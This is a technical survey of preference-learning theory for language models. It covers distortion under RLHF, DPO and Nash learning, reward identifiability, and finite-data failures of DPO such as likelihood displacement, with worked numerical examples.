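A limit on KL divergence can make the loss much larger. Suppose nearly everyone values a popular response at 1, a mediocre one at 1/s and a niche one at 0, but a tiny minority values only the niche one. If almost all comparisons involve the popular response, the fitted reward ranks the other two by how often they beat it. Both rarely do, but the minority's votes can put the niche response slightly ahead. This matters when the reference policy almost never produces the popular response and the KL limit keeps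 the trained policy from producing it much more often. RLHF then picks the niche response over the mediocre one that most people prefer.

In this construction the distortion grows exponentially with s. With the constants used in the proof, it is about 2 at s = 4.6 and about 220 at s = 10. The proof requires comparison data very unlike the reference policy's output. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the pairs come from the reference policy, as they do in the original DPO recipe.

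Correlated pairing can cause unlimited distortion at any value of s, even with no effective KL limit. The proof uses three equally common types of user and a chain of responses. At each step in the chain, the type with the highest utility loses all of it, and each of the other two types gains less than half that amount. Two of the three types gain, so the new response narrowly beats the previous one, but average utility falls. If almost all the comparisons in the data are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted reward rises at every step. RLHF then chooses the last response, whose average utility approaches zero as the chain grows. Gölz and colleagues are concerned about Chatbot Arena's leaderboard because Chatbot Arena also fits a Bradley–Terry model and oversamples new and highly ranked language models.

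### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This model can represent cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Training becomes a game in which each of two players chooses a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its policy's response to the other's. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same policy at equilibrium, and people prefer that policy's responses at least half the time against any other policy's.

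In the example with A, B and C, the equilibrium policy answers A 37% of the time, B 37% and C 26%. Any fixed answer would lose to one of the others. If A and B are the only options, the equilibrium policy always answers A. The game therefore resolves cycles, but it does not recover how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which comparisons leave out.

Munos and colleagues argue that a policy that mixes responses represents a divided population better than one that always gives the same response. In their example, three types of people each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent, and the pooled preferences form a cycle. When the three types are almost equally common, the equilibrium gives each of the three responses a probability near one third. RLHF without a KL penalty always gives the same response, and a tiny change in the population can switch it to a different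 one.

The version for language models penalises each player's KL divergence from the reference policy, which makes the equilibrium unique. Munos and colleagues approach this equilibrium with the Nash-MD algorithm. In each round, the algorithm raises the probability of responses that tend to beat a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. After T rounds, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)), where β is the KL coefficient. This bound assumes that every response has its own free parameter and that the preference probabilities are known exactly.

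For neural networks, Munos and colleagues used an approximate version of their algorithm and tested it on summarising text. Its best setting beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time, as judged by another language model. They caution that the comparison was not fair because the two methods relied on different learned models, and they did not present the result as evidence that Nash learning is superior.

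The stronger argument for the game is its low distortion. Gölz and colleagues prove that the exact equilibrium matches the lower bound on distortion, whatever the reference policy and the KL limit. This is because the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The shape of the sigmoid then ensures that its average utility is lower than that opponent's by at most the factor above. The result also does not depend on how often each pair of responses is compared, provided that every pair has some chance of appearing, because the preference model estimates each win rate separately.

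| Setting | RLHF and DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit, independent draws | Between about s and s²/4 | About s/2 |
| KL limit, data unlike the reference policy | Can grow exponentially with s | About s/2 |
| Correlated pairs, no effective KL limit | Can be unlimited at any s | About s/2 |

### Objections to the distortion standard

A method with a better worst case can still do worse for some populations. In the example with A, B and C, when the data include equally many comparisons of each pair, RLHF without a KL penalty produces B, the response with the highest average utility. The Nash mixture has an average utility of 1.8, a quarter less than B's 2.4.

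The ratio also depends on where zero lies, which comparisons don't determine. On the scale from 0 to 1, the majority valued A at 1/3 and B at 0. If they instead valued A at 1 and B at 2/3, every comparison would have the same probability and B would still be better by 0.2 on average, but the loss from answering A would fall from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.33.

Average utility is a debatable standard. The model measures the strength of people's preferences by how consistently they choose, so someone who chooses consistently on punctuation counts as caring more than someone who wavers over a medical question. The average can also be high when a minority is served badly. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a diverse population.

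Randomised answers also have a drawback. In a population split between A and B, each user sees one sampled answer, which may be the one they like least. A policy given each user's group could do better than any mixture. A later section covers whether developers adopted game-based methods.

### Axioms and aggregation error

Another way to judge a reward model is to check whether its ranking of responses satisfies axioms from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the ranking does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires the ranking to match the majority's preference on every pair whenever those preferences form a consistent order. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports that Ge, Halpern and colleagues examined both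 axioms in 2024 for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features.

The restriction to linear rewards matters for Pareto optimality. If every response has a free score and the pairs are independent draws, a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda count, so the fit ranks the two correctly. A linear reward must use the same weights for all responses, and may get a small unanimous preference wrong to fit larger differences elsewhere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates this with six responses and two kinds of voter, split 60% to 40%. As comparisons increased from 5 to 2,000 per pair, the Bradley–Terry fit converged more reliably on the wrong ranking, and the share of runs in which it violated each axiom rose to 100%. A rule that counted pairwise majorities and enforced unanimity never violated Pareto optimality, and satisfied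 majority consistency from 100 comparisons per pair onward.

Free scores do not guarantee majority consistency. In the previous section's example, the fit ranked B first even though A beat both rivals. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy found in 2026 that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can enforce both axioms. A single reward therefore does not have to violate them.

Dong and colleagues themselves study how the reward network's internal representation affects the loss from disagreement. If the representation makes two responses look identical, the network must give them the same score. They split a reward's excess loss over the best possible predictor into two parts:

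excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. The agreement cost arises when no single set of scores can fit the win rates that remain after this merging. In an example from Dong and colleagues, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two thirds of the time. If the representation merges two of them, the network must predict 50% for a pair whose true win rate is 67%. If it separates all three, no scores can fit the cycle. For rewards within certain bounds, Dong and colleagues prove that the agreement cost is at least a constant times the probability that three random responses form a clear cycle, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided pair. Like the triangle-curl of Wills and colleagues, this bound sets a minimum loss that a larger network cannot reduce.

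They conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse, and report that total loss was often lowest at an intermediate representation size in experiments with synthetic preferences, jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues. The theorem doesn't establish this conclusion, because it gives only lower bounds on the two parts of the loss, one of which falls as the other rises. A representation that only adds distinctions to a coarser one can still express every reward the coarser one could, so with unlimited data and exact fitting, the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise. In the example of the two-thirds cycle, that minimum is about 0.038 whether the representation merges all three responses, two of them or none. If the representations in the experiments were nested like this, the advantage of intermediate sizes must come from finite samples, imperfect fitting or limits placed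 on the reward.

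## How much of a reward can comparisons reveal?

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, everyone shares one reward, and developers can collect unlimited judgements. The comparisons then determine the exact reward gap between any two responses that people compare. These gaps do not fully identify the reward, and some of what they leave undetermined affects the trained policy.

### A free constant for each prompt

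Adding a constant c(x) to every reward for a prompt x changes neither the preference probabilities, as we saw in the first section, nor the KL-regularised optimum. The optimum stays the same because the constant multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/β) and the partition function Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. In each equivalence class, the implicit reward is the one whose partition function equals 1.

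The constant matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to filter a large pool of training data, or combines several reward models by taking the lowest of their scores. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that this minimum is meaningless if each model has its own constants, because a model with a very low constant for some prompt would supply the minimum for every response to it. The paper proposes a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls the average reward of the compared responses towards zero on every prompt. This makes the models comparable with one another, but their scores still can't show whether one prompt received better answers than another.

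In practice the constants are not arbitrary, because one network scores the responses to every prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to score 1,512 responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept each model's top 30%. The kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. Subtracting from each score the model's mean score for other answers to the same prompt preserved every ranking within a prompt, but lowered the average rating of the kept responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was largest for a model trained on pairwise preferences, so its constants carried information about quality that its loss did not require.

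Ratings can serve as a training target for the constants. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without a term that matched each prompt's mean score to its mean human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with this term selected responses rated 0.12 points higher but was slightly less accurate within prompts (75.3% versus 76.1%).

Comparing responses to different prompts would also determine the constants, and Sun and colleagues note that the theory allows it. They show that if quality is normally distributed within each prompt, responses to different prompts differ more in quality, on average, than responses to the same prompt, which should make them easier to judge. The proof doesn't address whether people can sensibly compare responses to unrelated requests, such as a poem and a bug fix.

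### Where the scale comes from

Choice sharpness s multiplies every utility gap, so doubling every utility and halving s leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine only the product of s and the utility gaps. Reward modelling fixes the scale by setting s to 1, as Zhu and colleagues do explicitly.

The convention affects how to read β. The optimal policy depends on r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If one team's annotators prefer the better response with twice the log-odds of another team's, the first team must use twice the β to get the same policy.

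Even the relative sizes of reward gaps depend on the assumed noise. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and C to D 99% of the time. The reward gap between C and D is then 2.09 times the gap between A and B under the Bradley–Terry model, but 1.82 times under Thurstone's model.

If annotators always picked the better response, unlimited comparisons would reveal only the order of the rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) find that noisy comparisons can therefore be more informative than noiseless ones. They stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

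The noise may also vary from response to response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response's utility as normally distributed with its own mean and standard deviation, and proves that preferences alone do not identify these two parameters. They can be identified from two absolute judgements, the probabilities that the utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. For example, if a response's utility exceeds 0 with probability 84% and exceeds 1 with probability 50%, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. Using the same thresholds for every prompt would also determine the prompt constants.

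### Comparisons that do not connect

The comparisons for a prompt form a graph in which each response is a point, and two points are joined if people compare those responses. If the graph is connected, meaning that a path links every pair of points, the reward gap between any two responses is the sum of the gaps along a path between them. The rewards are then unique up to a single added constant. If the graph has separate groups, each group has its own free constant. Fang and colleagues therefore define identifiability relative to the comparison graph.

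Suppose a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, the reference policy gives each a probability of 25%, and β = 1. People compare A only with B, and C only with D. They prefer A to B 90% of the time, and C to D 90% of the time. Minimising the DPO loss requires A to be nine times as probable as B, and C to be nine times as probable as D, but it places no condition on p, the total probability of A and B.

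| Probability of A or B (p) | A | B | C | D | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 89.1% | 9.9% | 0.325 |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% | 0.325 |
| 99% | 89.1% | 9.9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.325 |

Every value of p between 0 and 1 fits the data perfectly. Suppose A and B are correct answers, C and D are wrong, and C is merely better written than D. The policy in the first row gives a wrong answer 99% of the time and still has the lowest possible loss. Comparisons between B and C would determine p. If people were evenly split between them, p would have to be 90%.

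Two-stage RLHF has the same ambiguity. A reward model fits the data perfectly if it scores A 2.2 above B and C 2.2 above D, whatever the gap g between A and C. Exact optimisation then gives p = σ(g), which can be anything between 0 and 1. Training the reward model fixes g, but its value comes from how the network generalises.

Suppose A cites one source, B none, C three and D two. A reward model that uses only the number of sources learns a reward of 2.2 per source, so it scores C 4.4 above A, and p falls to about 1%. A reward model that uses only whether an answer is better written than its rival's typical style might place the two pairs at the same level. DPO also generalises, but through the weights of the language model. If every response had its own free parameter, and gradient descent started from the reference policy for DPO and from equal rewards for the reward model, both methods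 would end at p = 50%. Even that value would reflect the starting point, because the judgements give no reason to prefer it.

Most real datasets hold one judgement per pair, so they do not directly show even how far apart the two responses are in reward. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that standard RLHF learns how strong a preference is entirely by generalising across comparisons.

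A network's shared weights can link responses that no path of comparisons joins. Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons identify only the directions in parameter space that change some reward gap. Pukdee and colleagues use this idea to extend connectivity to networks. For any two rewards the network can represent, they divide the mean squared difference between the rewards' gaps on compared pairs by the variance of the rewards' difference across the responses of interest. The smallest such ratio is the connectivity degree. In the example, the degree is zero when each response's score can vary independently, because two rewards can agree on both compared gaps and disagree about the gap between A and C. Their bound on the squared error in reward gaps is inversely proportional to this degree.

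Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on real data. They trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four rewards on one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. SHP had over four times the connectivity of HH-RLHF, and its reward was more accurate (78.4% versus 74.0%). But the reward trained on PKU-SafeRLHF reached 74.8% with about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity. Training on UltraFeedback gave the best accuracy, 82.2%, with less connectivity than SHP but larger reward gaps. Four datasets are too few to establish how much connectivity matters in practice.

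### Which ambiguities matter for a policy

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether an ambiguity in the reward matters in a given application. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also produce the same result. The table applies this test to the ambiguities above.

| Ambiguity in the reward | Changes the best answer to one prompt? | Changes the KL-regularised policy? | Changes a selection across prompts? |
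|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for each prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Common scale | No | Yes, unless β changes by the same factor | No |
| Gap between unconnected groups of responses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Their theorems cover sequential problems, in which each step (a token, for a language model) has its own reward. Unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of every pair of complete trajectories determine the reward except for changes on steps that can never occur and potential shaping, which adds to each step's reward the discounted change in some function of the state. Over a whole trajectory these additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, so shaping moves reward between steps without changing which policy is optimal.

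In that theorem, the starting term must be the same for every starting state, because annotators can compare trajectories that start in different states. In preference datasets, annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the reward for each prompt doesn't change the comparisons.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity in the reward left by most data sources does not prevent finding an optimal policy in the same environment. This conclusion requires data on every possible trajectory, which the four-response example lacks. They warn that the reward's values in states far from those where it was learned will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies.

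### Reward, attention and default choices

An even split of votes may mean that two responses are equally good, or that annotators overlooked an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this with

log-odds of choosing the first response = b + a × (reward gap)

The reward here is the judgement that people would reach after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier a is a nonnegative choice sharpness that can differ from pair to pair. The default b covers influences such as display order or a confident tone.

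If people choose A over B half the time, the two may be equally good. But A may also be better by 3, with people either not noticing the difference (a = 0) or noticing it fully (a = 1) while B's confident tone pulls them equally far the other way (b = −3). Xing proves that for any rewards and any attention levels, some set of defaults reproduces every choice probability exactly. Even if there are no defaults, any rewards that order each compared pair as the majority does will fit, given suitable attention levels. Passive comparisons, which record only who chose what, therefore can't separate reward from attention and defaults, no matter how many a developer collects. This ambiguity arises even without the disagreements between annotators discussed in the previous section.

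Comparisons can recover the reward up to scale and a constant if attention is the same for every pair, there are no defaults, and the graph is connected. Equal attention alone is not enough, because annotators may also have a bias towards some responses, such as those in a familiar format. If the default for a pair is the difference between the two responses' biases, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, but its scores mix reward and bias. Passing the triangle test therefore doesn't show that the scores measure considered quality. If the only default is an effect of display order, showing each pair in both orders removes it, because b changes sign and cancels in the average, but attention and the reward gap remain confounded.

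Measuring how people decide, as well as what they choose, could help reveal the size of a reward gap. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The true gap was known, and participants' sensitivity to it varied sixfold. Choices carried almost no information about the gap's absolute size (0.0001 bits), while response times carried 0.035 bits. Participants took an average of 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. Looking at one item for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, though gaze may follow a decision as well as influence it.

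Response times may be less useful for text. An annotator who misses a factual error may take as long as one who faces a real tie. Response times also vary with reading speed and task difficulty, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare them only within groups, such as the judgements of one annotator. In simulations, their method needed 61% to 83% of the data that a Bradley–Terry fit used to reach the same performance. In their language-model experiments, they measured preference strength by agreement between annotators instead of response times.

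Lower attention increases the number of labels needed, even when the attention level is known. When the gap is 1, Xing's lower bound implies that identifying the better of two responses with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels if a = 1 and at least 325 if a = 0.1.

### Estimation from finite data

With finite data, a Bradley–Terry fit may have no finite solution. Fang and colleagues cite a condition that Ford proved in 1957. If the responses are divided into any two groups, each group must contain a response that beat one in the other. Otherwise, raising every score in an undefeated group always improves the fit, so the scores grow without limit.

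Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the size of the parameters. They assume that the true reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ⋆ · φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d features, such as the output of a frozen language model without its last layer. The features have length at most L, and θ⋆ has length at most B and entries that sum to zero. Judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ from n comparisons then satisfies

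‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_(Σ + λI) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

Here C is a universal constant, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number, which can be zero if the comparisons cover every direction that θ could take. The matrix Σ depends on which responses people compared, and it defines the norm:

‖v‖²_Σ = average over the compared pairs of (v · (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)))²

With λ = 0, the left-hand side of the bound is the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues note that this rate is essentially the best possible.

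The factor γ reflects how little a nearly unanimous judgement reveals about the size of a reward gap. It equals 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)), where R bounds that gap. Zhu and colleagues use R = LB in this lemma and R = 2LB in their version for rankings split into pairs. The larger value is the safe one, because two features of length L can differ by 2L. Raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee by about 870.

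When there is one prompt and each response has its own parameter, Σ is the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph. If the graph is connected, the norm is zero only in the direction that shifts all the scores equally, which the sum-to-zero rule excludes. In the four-response example the graph is not connected, and the norm is also zero in the direction (1, 1, −1, −1), which raises A and B and lowers C and D. An error in that direction can be any size without changing the norm, so the bound does not limit p.

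Having only a few comparisons between the groups only partly solves the problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons are between B and C, with each winning half, and the rest are divided equally between the original two pairs. The standard error of the gap between B and C is then about 0.2, compared with 0.05 for the gap between A and B. Collecting more comparisons within the two pairs would barely improve the estimate of p.

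The estimated reward can therefore have a small average error on compared pairs but a large error elsewhere. A policy that maximises the estimated reward may favour the responses where that error is largest, so Zhu and colleagues add a pessimistic algorithm, which a later section covers.

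## What goes wrong when DPO is trained on finite data?

Most preference datasets contain only one judgement for each pair of responses, so in the data one response is preferred to the other 100% of the time. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when preferences are unanimous, the KL penalty from which DPO is derived has no effect.

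### How unanimous data defeat the KL penalty

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time. If one person judges the pair, the winner's observed win rate is 100%. With three independent judges, all three would still agree 52% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 80% implies a reward gap of 1.39, but a win rate of 100% implies an infinite gap. The RLHF optimum multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by exp(gap/β), so an infinite gap reduces the loser's probability to zero for any β.

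The DPO loss has the same problem. Write m for the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response against the rejected one:

m = log(π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)) − log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

The loss on one comparison is log(1 + exp(−βm)), which keeps falling as m grows. The coefficient β affects only how far the policy has moved when the loss reaches a given level. The loss reaches 0.01 when βm is about 4.6. By then, the winner's odds have been multiplied by about 100 if β = 1, and by about 10²⁰ if β = 0.1.

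Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three responses and one comparison of each pair, which together ranked the responses in a clear order. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on always giving the top response, at every β they tried. They expect the opposite failure to be more common in real data, where many responses appear once and lose. DPO then pushes such a response towards zero probability because one person preferred another.

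Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the reward-model loss has a finite minimiser. The loss has no finite minimiser when each response's score can vary independently and each response appears in only one comparison, so the proof does not cover that case.

### IPO and its finite target

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds as much log-odds as raising it from 50% to 91%, so an objective built on log-odds puts great weight on near-certain preferences. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the win rate itself. Let μ be the distribution that supplied the responses in the data, and let w(y) be the probability that people prefer y to a random response from μ. The objective is

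maximise over π: E[w(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the RLHF objective with w(y) as the reward, so its optimum reweights the reference policy by exp(w(y)/β). For any two responses y and y′, the optimal shift in log-odds is

m(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′)) / β

Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, this shift can never exceed 1/β.

The remaining steps turn this equation into a loss that needs no estimate of w. One could minimise the squared difference between its two sides. Azar and colleagues show that replacing w(y) − w(y′) with a single judgement, 1 if y won and 0 if it lost, changes that loss only by a constant. The proof requires the two responses to be independent draws from μ. Each comparison then enters twice, once in each order, with a target of 1/β for the winner against the loser and 0 for the loser against the winner:

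½(m − 1/β)² + ½m² = (m − 1/(2β))² + constant

IPO loss = E[(m − 1/(2β))²]

For a pair seen once, IPO training therefore stops when the winner's log-odds over the loser have risen by 1/(2β) from the reference policy. This multiplies the odds by 1.65 if β = 1 and by 148 if β = 0.1. If many people judge the pair and 80% prefer A, the targets of 1/(2β) and −1/(2β) average to 0.3/β, so a divided vote moves the policy less than a unanimous one. If the reference policy makes two responses equally likely and the preference is unanimous, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10, while DPO gives it 100% at both values.

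A finite target may be too small to correct the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds the same margin to the reference log-odds of every pair. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, then at β = 0.1 the exact IPO solution still makes the rejected response 6.7 times as likely. Such a limited correction seems reasonable when it is based on one vote, but less reasonable if the vote is right and the reference policy's error is serious.

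IPO also doesn't prevent probability from moving from the compared responses to others. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO limits the change in the ratio of two responses' probabilities but not the change in either probability. Both probabilities could fall by a factor of 100 without changing the loss.

### Why an explicit reward model suffers less

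Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust than DPO in practice because reward models underfit. When the data are unanimous, the reward-model loss is also lowest at an infinite gap, but developers regularise reward models, which keeps the scores from becoming extreme. With finite scores, the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. If all scores lie between −R and R, the exact RLHF optimum can't raise any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(2R/β). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the reward model as an important source of regularisation that DPO removes.

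The benefit comes from the underfitting, though, not from having a second stage. Suppose a reward model stops training with a reward gap of 4.6 on some pair, which is a loss of 0.01. At β = 0.1, the exact RLHF optimum shifts the odds between the two responses by a factor of 10²⁰, just as DPO does at the same loss. PPO may stop well short of that optimum, but developers can also stop DPO early, a safeguard that Azar and colleagues mention. Unlike DPO, online RLHF applies a KL penalty to the policy's own responses, including those missing from the dataset.

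### Minimisers that favour unseen responses

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can go badly wrong on a response missing from the data. Its example has three responses and one comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO minimiser | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

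If the trained policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is zero whenever b is zero and a is positive, so the policy in the second row fits the data perfectly even though it almost always gives a response that nobody has judged. RLHF cannot produce that policy, because its optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by a finite factor, and y₃, whose reference probability is zero, therefore keeps probability zero.

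This example completes the proof of a more general theorem by Xu and colleagues. It states that, for a given dataset, the policies that maximise the KL-penalised objective for some reward minimising the reward-model loss are a proper subset of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. Each one minimises the DPO loss because its implicit reward equals the fitted reward up to a constant for each prompt, so its DPO loss equals the minimum reward-model loss. Xu and colleagues call the smaller set the PPO policies, but their proof uses the closed-form optimum, so the theorem concerns an ideal optimiser, not PPO as developers run it.

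The word "proper" depends on the reference policy giving a response exactly zero probability. Language models compute probabilities with a softmax, which gives every response a positive probability. Suppose the reference probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001, with β = 0.1. If the reward model scores y₃ 0.84 above y₁, the RLHF optimum makes y₃ nine times as likely as y₁, as in the DPO minimiser above. More generally, any policy that gives every response a positive probability is the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward. RLHF and DPO can therefore reach the same policies if the reward model can represent every such reward.

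A softmax also can't make b exactly zero, so a real network only approaches these minimisers. Song and colleagues further object that the counterexample lets the learned reward be arbitrarily wrong and assumes a unanimous preference, which requires an unbounded true reward. They prove that DPO can fail without those features, and the next section covers their result.

The way the network generalises determines which minimiser training approaches, as in the previous section's four-response example. Xu and colleagues ran a small test with eight prompts, eight responses and comparisons of only some pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low because its KL penalty applied to the responses it sampled.

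### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also make a preferred response less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4, the rejected one 0.4 and everything else 0.2, and training changes these to 0.2, 0.02 and 0.78. The preferred response's probability has halved, but it is now 10 times the rejected one's instead of equal to it, so at β = 1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.10.

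During DPO training, the average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The gradient might seem to rule displacement out, since it pushes the preferred response up. If every response had its own logit (its score before the softmax), a small step on a single comparison would indeed always raise the winner's probability. But a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this embedding with a vector for that token, called its unembedding. For one-token responses, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction

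(unembedding of the preferred token) − (unembedding of the rejected token)

Every token whose unembedding points in that direction gains, whether or not it appears in the data. Suppose one axis of the embedding represents how negative an answer is, and training teaches the model to prefer "No" to "Never". "No" is less negative than "Never", and "Yes" lies further in the same direction. The table shows the result of moving the embedding 1.5 units that way while holding the unembeddings fixed.

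| Token | Position on the axis | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| No | 1 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Never | 2 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one comparison between single tokens. They treat the hidden embeddings and the unembeddings as free parameters and assume infinitely small training steps. Write W_z for the unembedding of token z. At each moment, the log-probability of the preferred token falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this quantity is:

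W_w · W_l + Σ π(z) W_z · (W_w − W_l), summing over all other tokens z

The first term is large when the two answers have similar unembeddings, and the sum is large when likely alternatives lie in the direction of training.

Experiments with real models produced the same pattern. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers to prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, repeating this for ten prompts. The preferred token's average probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96, depending on the model and the pair of tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the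 lost probability went to variants such as "yes". Earlier explanations of displacement included limited model capacity, long responses, multiple training examples and the initial fine-tuning. These experiments show that displacement doesn't require long responses or multiple examples, and it also occurred without the initial fine-tuning.

For longer responses, the theorem adds terms that depend on the hidden embeddings along each response. Razin and colleagues simplify them into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the preferred and rejected responses, then

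CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher CHES score should mean more displacement. To test this, DPO was run on separate groups of 512 comparisons from UltraFeedback, chosen at different points in the ranking by score. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits separating the two responses in a comparison, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

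In the most worrying experiment, DPO training meant to make models refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from a model that already refused most such prompts, then ran DPO with refusals as the preferred responses. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so one refusal had to be the rejected response. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Held-out prompts showed similar drops.

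Training only on the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but keeping more brought the drop back. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses, which a later section explains as a form of pessimism, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too. They note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

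### The squeezing effect and its limits

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different explanation based on the softmax. A gradient step that only lowers the probability of one token raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token gains most. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, one unit step against the last changes them to about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token gains about 0.08, mostly from the two tokens that were not rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and show that it is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely.

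Ren and Sutherland tracked how the probabilities of responses changed during DPO in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 comparisons from datasets of other systems' responses. Preferred responses, rejected responses and rephrasings of both became less likely. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the model's most likely token, summed over the positions of the preferred response, rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). Ren and Sutherland suggest that this increase could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

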